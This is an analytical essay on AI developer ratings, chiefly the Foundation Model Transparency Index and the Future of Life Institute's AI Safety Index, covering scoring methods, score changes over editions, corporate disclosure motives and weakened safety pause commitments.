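Two researchers score every answer separately. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that they agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores that year and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could contest them. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised their scores by nearly ten points on average. That gain includes both corrections and new disclosures, so it does not show how much companies published because of the private draft scores.

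The scoring is fairly generous. In the first two editions, the researchers usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point. Since 2025, a developer can also earn some points by saying it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. That rule is probably why Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for disclosing usage data even though no company published detailed usage figures for its model.

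The index has had three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Average | Range | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Meta |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, rated together |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | IBM |

The exact average for 2025 was 40.69, which the makers sometimes give as 40.

### What companies revealed in 2024

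For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they kept all 100 questions but asked each company to answer them in a report that the researchers would publish. They contacted 19 developers, and 14 agreed.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports 233 pieces of information that companies had not made public before, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of these disclosures were too vague to earn a point, but the rest added 14.2 points to the average score. Without them, the average would have been about 44 instead of 58.

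The other seven points of the rise since 2023 are much weaker evidence that the index changed anything. Some came from companies pointing to documents that were already public, and others may reflect new models or the change in which companies took part. The researchers could easily have missed public documents in 2023. When Wan and colleagues searched for disclosures on behalf of six companies in 2025, they also ran an AI agent, which found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company.

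The 14.2 points are the most direct evidence from any technology scorecard that a rating produced disclosure. Companies released the new facts in reports written for the index or in documents they updated during scoring. The developer Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, causing 207 tonnes of carbon emissions. AI21 Labs published its first model card (a document describing a model's properties and limits) for the model it submitted. Across all companies, the score for computing power rose from 17% to 51%.

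The index may not have been the companies' only motive for disclosing information. Some told the researchers that they took part because their customers had asked for more transparency. Voluntary codes from the White House and the G7 had also called for transparency reports. Without the index, companies might have published some of the same facts later or shared them only with customers.

The new disclosures also varied in value. The largest number were about the workers who produce and label training data, mainly because several companies clarified that they had not used such workers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about a tool for detecting AI-generated text, which the company had withdrawn because the tool was inaccurate. OpenAI's score rose by one point, while AI21's rose by 50.

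The six companies that the researchers first rated in 2024 averaged 57.5 points, only one point less than the eight they had rated before. The companies that EFF first rated in 2014 had also scored nearly as well as those it had rated for years. Both groups in the index had received the same invitation to write a report, which suggests that the invitation mattered more than any embarrassment over a low score in 2023.

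Bommasani and colleagues also describe an earlier rating of AI products that did have a small comparison group. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' systems and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The first three companies had narrowed their accuracy gaps considerably, while the gaps at Amazon and Kairos were about as large as those at the first three had been in 2017.

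Two unrated companies are too few for a firm conclusion. However, the study measured how well the products worked, so companies could not improve their results just by publishing more. Like the spam rankings, it exposed a technical fault that engineers could fix.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real

For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues kept nine questions unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Many of the adapted questions were stricter. A developer could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier, such as those that now required only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

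The set of companies also changed. The five from 2024 that dropped out (Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the BigCode group) had averaged about 63 points. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined, and so received no score. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

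Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, although Anthropic discussed its draft scores with the researchers at length. The researchers compiled reports for these two and the four newcomers from public sources. These six companies averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own reports. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in transparency, because the six also did worse on questions about things that are public by nature, such as whether the developer has released its code. But they also missed the chance to disclose new information in a report. Such disclosures added 14 points on average in 2024.

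Comparing different groups of companies shows how much these changes matter. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Companies compared | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | -17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | -6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | -1.9 |
| The nine, leaving out IBM and Writer | 54.0 | 39.4 | -14.6 |

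The 17-point drop in the average shrinks to about 6 points when the comparison covers only companies scored both times. Among those that wrote their own reports both times, the average hardly fell, but only because IBM and Writer made large gains while all the others lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while Amazon lost only two points. Because the questions were harder, a company that lost a few points may have disclosed as much as before, or more.

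The scores cannot show how much of the remaining fall would survive on identical questions, since only nine questions stayed the same. Wan and colleagues instead give examples of information that companies had disclosed in 2024 and withheld in 2025:

- AI21 no longer gave the size of its training data, the computing power it had used, or the resulting energy use and emissions.
- OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power, which in 2024 it had said was Microsoft.
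- Meta named the type of chip it had used, but not how many.
- Mistral had released the weights of the model it submitted in 2024, but kept those of its 2025 flagship private.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Openness therefore declined at several large developers, though by much less than the 17-point drop suggests.

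AI21's emissions figure first became public through the 2024 index, so at least one of the gains lasted for only one edition. AI21 moved on to a new model and did not publish the same information about it, though it had not deleted the old figure. A company's promise to notify users of government requests stays in force until the company withdraws it, but an AI developer has to decide what to disclose each time it releases a model. A disclosure that the index prompts can therefore lapse even if nobody decides to become more secretive.

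Companies can also use the index's questions as a checklist, as IBM did. Wan and colleagues supplied sample answers for the first time in 2025, and IBM copied the format of these samples in almost every answer. Its score rose from 64 to 95, and it answered six questions that no other company did.

### Why developers keep information secret

Wan and colleagues link the decline to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. Developers have invested heavily in computing power and may not want rivals to learn how they use it. Anthropic gave the same reason for not disclosing information on 27 indicators. It said the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected "competitive advantages and intellectual property".

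Lawsuits are a better explanation for secrecy about training data. Many developers face claims that they trained their models on copyrighted work without permission, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A developer that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Access to training data was the only subject on which the average score fell between 2023 and 2024, from 20% to 7%, even though the questions stayed the same. In 2025 only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. But copyright cases do not explain why developers also hide how much computing power they use.

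Companies also had practical reasons for not disclosing information. In 2024, they told the researchers that lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to approve a disclosure, which was especially slow at large firms. Some companies did not have the information because a supplier or customer held it.

Wan and colleagues underrate how much the pressures to be transparent differ between companies. They argue that industry-wide pressures cannot explain most of the differences between companies, since IBM earned every upstream point in 2025 while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company values it. IBM may value openness more than its rivals do, but it also has less to lose from it. IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, and it advertises its models as trustworthy to business customers, who may want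 to know what data a model was trained on. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Developers disclosed least about computing power for the models that outsiders think used the most of it.

The index probably puts some pressure on the largest developers, but not enough to make them compete for first place. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, ranked between fourth and ninth out of 13 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

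### Whether disclosure helps attackers or competitors

Google made the most detailed case for secrecy. It told the researchers that details of its training data could help someone "poison" the data by planting material in it to corrupt the model. It also declined to say how much computing power it had used. Google argued that this number, combined with facts about a model's design and data, could help competitors copy its methods and help attackers look for weaknesses.

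The index's makers reply that a developer can answer their security question with "minimal, if any, loss to security". To answer it, a company has to describe the measures that protect a model's weights, which it can do in general terms without giving a thief instructions. Anthropic and Google both earned this point, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

The same question also provides some evidence that the index had an effect in 2025. An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked at 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models' weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index had published something about how they protected theirs, and Wan and colleagues report that some companies made new disclosures because of the index. The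 two groups of companies differ, so comparing them doesn't show how many companies the index influenced.

The reply is convincing for that question but less so for some others. A general account of security measures reveals little, but the exact design of a model could save a competitor months of work. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some disclosures involve trade-offs, and say they want to begin with those that have no downside for companies. They also note that a company can share sensitive information with regulators or customers without publishing it. The index does not count such private sharing, so a developer with a low score may still be doing it.

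Some disclosures help people defend against attacks. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a report Anthropic published in September on misuse of its models, including for surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic writes such reports partly to help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar threats. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should decide what to publish by asking who will use it and for what decisions. The index, by contrast, gives one point for every answer, whether or not anyone is likely to use it.

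New laws will make the next edition harder to interpret. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues matched some of their questions to the official template for that summary. They expect scores to rise as a result. A rise on those questions would be evidence that the law works, much as the GDPR explains many of the privacy gains in RDR's index. The researchers may also have influenced the rules, since Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act.

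The heads of the leading companies have promised more openness. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as wanting the company to be "extremely transparent" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that the public "deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie proposes that the companies start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model. In the 2025 index, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned a point on any of the nine questions about computing power.

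## Grading AI developers' safety practices: the AI Safety Index and other ratings

For the AI Safety Index, experts judge whether a developer's tests and safeguards are good enough, not just whether it has disclosed them. Since the Future of Life Institute launched the index in December 2024, more companies have answered its questions, and Anthropic has published a whistleblowing policy that the institute had asked for. But international pledges and new laws explain most of the other safety policies companies adopted in that time. The four companies with the best grades have also weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous.

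### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collect evidence from the companies' own documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send each company a survey about subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. The institute publishes all this evidence in grading sheets. The staff stopped collecting evidence for the July edition on 3 June.

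Seven reviewers, most of them academics, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They used a written scale with an absolute standard, so a company does not earn a good grade just by doing better than its rivals. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), for example, a C for risk assessment meant a serious effort "with notable limitations", and a D meant that the company's assessments were too weak to show how risky its models were.

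Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a domain. The institute converts their letters into points, averages the reviewers' points in each domain, and then averages the six domains. These are Anthropic's grades from July 2026:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, and outsiders' part in them | C+ | 2.3 |
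| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, known incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published policy on which dangers the company tests for and how it will respond | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers | B | 3.0 |
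| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation | B+ | 3.3 |
| **Average** | | | | **2.55** |

Anthropic's published score is 2.66. The institute seems to round each domain average down to the nearest letter grade, so a 2.9 appears as a B-. The 2024 edition also printed the exact domain scores. Anthropic's were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, and their unweighted average is its published total of 2.13.

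Because the domains have equal weight but contain different numbers of indicators, some indicators count for more than others. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on governance would count for one twenty-fourth of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing for one sixtieth.

### Grades in four editions

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
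|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
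| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not rated | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | not rated | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | *42* | *33* | *35* | *37* |
| *Reviewers* | *7* | *6* | *8* | *7* |

The six companies graded in all four editions of the AI Safety Index averaged 1.25 points in the first, 1.57 in the second, 1.74 in the third and 1.63 in the fourth. Much of the early rise came from new criteria. In 2024 the domain now called Information Sharing covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers and what company leaders said about catastrophic risks. The institute also marked companies down one grade step if they did not engage with its survey.

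The July 2025 index moved lobbying from this domain to another and added indicators such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. Answering the survey became one indicator among several. Anthropic's grade in the domain rose from D+ to A-, OpenAI's from D- to B and Google DeepMind's from D to B. These increases account for at least two-thirds of the rise in Anthropic's total and about half of the rise in OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's total would have fallen without its increase in this domain.

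A change in method may also explain the brief recovery of the Chinese companies. In July 2025 the institute acknowledged that its approach was "rather Western-centric", because it rewarded voluntary self-governance even in companies that already had to follow Chinese regulations. For the December edition, the institute gave reviewers a summary of those regulations, and Yi Zeng, an AI professor in Beijing, joined the panel. DeepSeek and Z.ai then gained 0.65 and 0.50 points, more than any other company. Both companies' scores fell back in the next edition, although Zeng was still on the panel and reviewers still had the summary.

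The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators in July 2026 came from the edition before, but two of the eight reviewers had left and a new one had joined. Only four people (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have served on all four panels. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points, from a C+ to a C, and a slight difference in one reviewer's opinion could cause a change that small. The institute's full report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

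### Whistleblowing policies

Because the total scores are so unstable, they are poor evidence of what companies did, and specific requests are more useful. The clearest request concerned whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that only OpenAI had published its full policy on how staff can raise concerns and what protection they get. The institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs.

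The Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described their policies to the institute, and that Anthropic had promised to publish its own soon. Anthropic had done so by the July 2026 edition. Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published a full policy, but they had shared details through the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. So one of the four companies did what the institute asked within a year, two did part of it, and xAI did not publish a policy.

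On 30 July 2025, less than two weeks after the index came out, a coalition of whistleblowing and AI organisations also began campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, cites the index as evidence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which led the campaign, had also helped the institute assess the companies' policies. The two efforts reinforced each other, and the dates cannot show which mattered more to Anthropic.

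New rules are a weaker alternative explanation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and to tell them their rights, but it does not require them to publish the policy. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI mentions publication on a website only as one way to make the policy available to staff. A company preparing to follow these rules would have had a policy ready, but the institute and the campaigners gave it a more direct reason to publish the policy.

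OpenAI's policy had a different cause. The company published it only after news reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising the company. This scandal came before the institute made its request.

A published policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats people who speak up. Reviewers in 2026 thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found similar gaps between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

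### Answering the institute's survey

| Edition | Companies that gave substantial answers |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 of 6: xAI, Zhipu AI |
| July 2025 | 3 of 7: OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 5 of 9: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

In 2024 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. All four have since answered the institute's survey. Meta did so in the first edition after the institute recommended that it complete the survey. Over the same period, companies became less willing to report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

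The institute's requests and grades are the obvious reason several companies started answering its survey, since the law doesn't require them to, and no scandal explains the change. However, the institute also made the survey easier to complete by cutting it from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition.

But answering a survey is one of the easiest things a company can do to improve its grade, much like joining a coalition to earn a star from EFF in 2011. The value depends on what the answers reveal. The whistleblowing details, for example, were new. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of "broad internal use" of the model, which is useful to know because a dangerous model can do harm inside a company before the public can use it.

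Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Employees told Ranking Digital Rights something similar, but Tegmark's claim comes from the rater and doesn't name a company or a policy. Companies can also stop participating. xAI had answered every survey until 2026, then ignored that year's and received its first F.

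### First safety frameworks, and the pledges and laws behind them

In December 2024 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published a safety framework. The index cannot have prompted them to do so, because they published before it existed. Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI each received an F in this domain. In February 2025 Meta published its first framework and xAI published a draft.

Meta and xAI had another reason to publish quickly besides their bad grades. All six companies in the index's first edition had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which committed signatories to publishing a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline explains why Meta and xAI published when they did, though the index may have reminded them of it two months beforehand.

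The institute has a slightly better claim to have influenced xAI's final framework. In July 2025 it told the company to raise its draft to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and xAI had published the final version by the December edition. Reviewers still found that the framework covered few risks and did not specify what xAI would do after a model crossed a threshold.

Z.ai's case shows how little a pledge or a grade can achieve alone. The company signed the pledge in Seoul and received a failing grade in this domain in 2024. The institute asked it to publish the framework it had promised in July 2025 and again in December. Z.ai still had no framework in July 2026, although it had answered every survey and so almost certainly knew about the criticism.

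Since then, rules with penalties have replaced much of the voluntary system:

| | Who it covers | What developers must disclose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that signed | A safety framework, in public | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Companies that sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | For the riskiest models, a framework and a report on each model, both to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where these help to manage the risks | Fines under the AI Act, from August 2026 |
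| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers of the most powerful models | A framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played, both in public | Up to $1 million per violation |

The institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. The five companies with frameworks (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) are all American-owned. The four without them are Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. The American companies each had at least a draft before California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so the law cannot be why they first wrote frameworks, though it now prevents them from simply withdrawing them.

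Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth has several possible causes. In December 2025 the institute told it to test its models more thoroughly, explain its methods and answer the survey. By the next edition Meta had reported more tests, published a more detailed framework and answered the survey. These changes closely match the institute's advice, but SB 53 had also taken effect in between, and reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle.

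### Weaker promises to pause

The most expensive promise in a safety framework is to stop developing a profitable model. The Seoul signatories had pledged to set conditions for pausing if they could not manage a model's risks. In July 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research, described the changes. In an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause once a model crossed certain thresholds, whatever other companies did. Under the newest version, Anthropic will only consider a pause, and only if its competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely". One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat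 had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry.

Some of the same companies have publicly supported a pause that everyone would join. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. But these proposals depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms outsiders can verify. None of the proposals defines what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

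The institute had included "conditional pauses" as an indicator from the start, and in 2024 reviewers complained that no framework defined them well enough. Companies therefore knew that clearer promises would help their grades, but they made weaker ones. Competition is the most likely reason. Tegmark told Krishan that people at the companies feel "trapped in this race". SB 53 may have added to the pressure, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an unconditional promise is a legal risk.

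The grades did little to discourage the retreat. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers credited Anthropic for detailed thresholds and commitments to outside review, which evidently outweighed the promise it had dropped. Telecom companies had similarly risen in the RDR Index by improving their governance disclosures while revealing less about shutdowns.

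Anthropic also dropped two practices that reviewers had praised in July 2025. It had run the only human trial of whether a company's flagship model helps people carry out a biological attack, and it did not train its models on users' conversations. By December it had skipped the trial for its latest model and had started training on conversations by default. Its total score rose slightly, from 2.64 to 2.67. By July 2026 none of the nine companies was running such trials on the models the institute examined, and one reviewer called this omission "a big threat vector".

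### Other ratings of AI developers

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only developers' published frameworks. It examines how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, plans its safeguards and assigns responsibility. Its ratings are narrower than the AI Safety Index but more detailed.

The two ratings are not independent. In July 2025 the institute took its assessment of safety frameworks from SaferAI. In 2026 it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own reviewers assigned the grades. Criticisms of the same framework in both ratings are therefore not fully separate findings.

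Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch, which assesses how companies work to prevent catastrophes, and AISafetyClaims.org, which examines what companies claim about the safety of their models. Stein-Perlman last updated both sites in September 2025. The institute used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research for its 2026 edition but had to add the newer research itself. A project run by one person can stop at any time, and companies have little reason to improve for a rating that nobody is updating.

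A 2025 study scored 16 companies on whether their public behaviour matched eight White House commitments from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average company earned little more than half of the available points. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 said nothing about how they did it.

The institute leaves security spending out of its index because companies rarely disclose it. That is reasonable, but it means a company with excellent security could receive the same grade as one with almost none.

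Testing the models avoids some of this problem. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that rates how models behave as autonomous agents. Scores varied widely, and models with openly released weights did worst. A company cannot raise this kind of score by rewriting a policy, though it could train a model to do well on the particular tests.

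### Objections to the index, and the institute's replies

The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment. Two experts can read the same evidence and emphasise different indicators. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. One disagreement was about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, on which there was almost no evidence. Some reviewers found nothing to assess, and others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation.

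The institute replies that experts need this freedom to focus on what matters most, but admits the result is less consistent. It publishes its evidence so readers can judge for themselves. It could also publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers, which would show whether a change of a tenth of a point is meaningful.

Critics also have reason to question the institute's neutrality. It campaigns for strict controls on AI, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share its fears about the technology. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until scientists agree that it is safe. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) lists that statement among the institute's own projects, so a company can gain credit for supporting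 its rater's campaign.

That endorsement has little effect on the scores. If reviewers weight the ten information-sharing indicators equally, getting an A instead of an F for it adds 0.07 points to the total. The Existential Safety domain matters more, since it makes up a sixth of the score and reflects the institute's main concern. Without it, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9, but the ranking of the nine companies would stay the same, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are only 0.01 points apart. The institute's views lower scores across the industry but do little to favour one company over another.

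The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it leaves the grading to them. This answers the suspicion that its staff adjust the results, but not the complaint about who picks the reviewers and the indicators.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models. Reviewers do sometimes count open weights against a company. In 2024 they criticised Meta because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But Mistral also failed because it had no safety framework and did badly on safety benchmarks, and it could improve on both without withholding its models' weights.

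Low grades can also hide improvement. An F covers every score from zero to just under 0.7, and in July 2026 six of the nine companies had an F for existential safety. Reviewers noted that Meta had begun to engage with the most serious risks, but its grade in that domain stayed at F, so a manager there who had argued for the new work could not point to a better grade. The 2024 edition printed domain scores to two decimal places, which would have shown such a change, but the 2026 scorecard gives only letters for the domains.

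The institute partly makes up for this by publishing exact totals and listing each company's progress beside its recommendations. It also argues that companies building such powerful systems should meet an absolute standard, and that the leader's C+ is accurate. Both points are fair, but a company deciding what to do next can learn more from the recommendations than from its grade.

The index relies mostly on what companies publish. The institute concedes that it cannot verify their claims and often cannot tell a company with weak safeguards from one that discloses little. Its survey adds information, but the same companies supply the answers. News reports and independent benchmarks provide some check, especially in the Current Harms domain. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Users of EFF's messaging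 scorecard made the mistake of treating its scores as certifying the safety of apps.

Auditors with access to a company's records could check much more. Reviewers have called for independent checks since the first edition, and in 2026 they still found that almost no company had secured a truly independent review of its safety tests. That may soon change. Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
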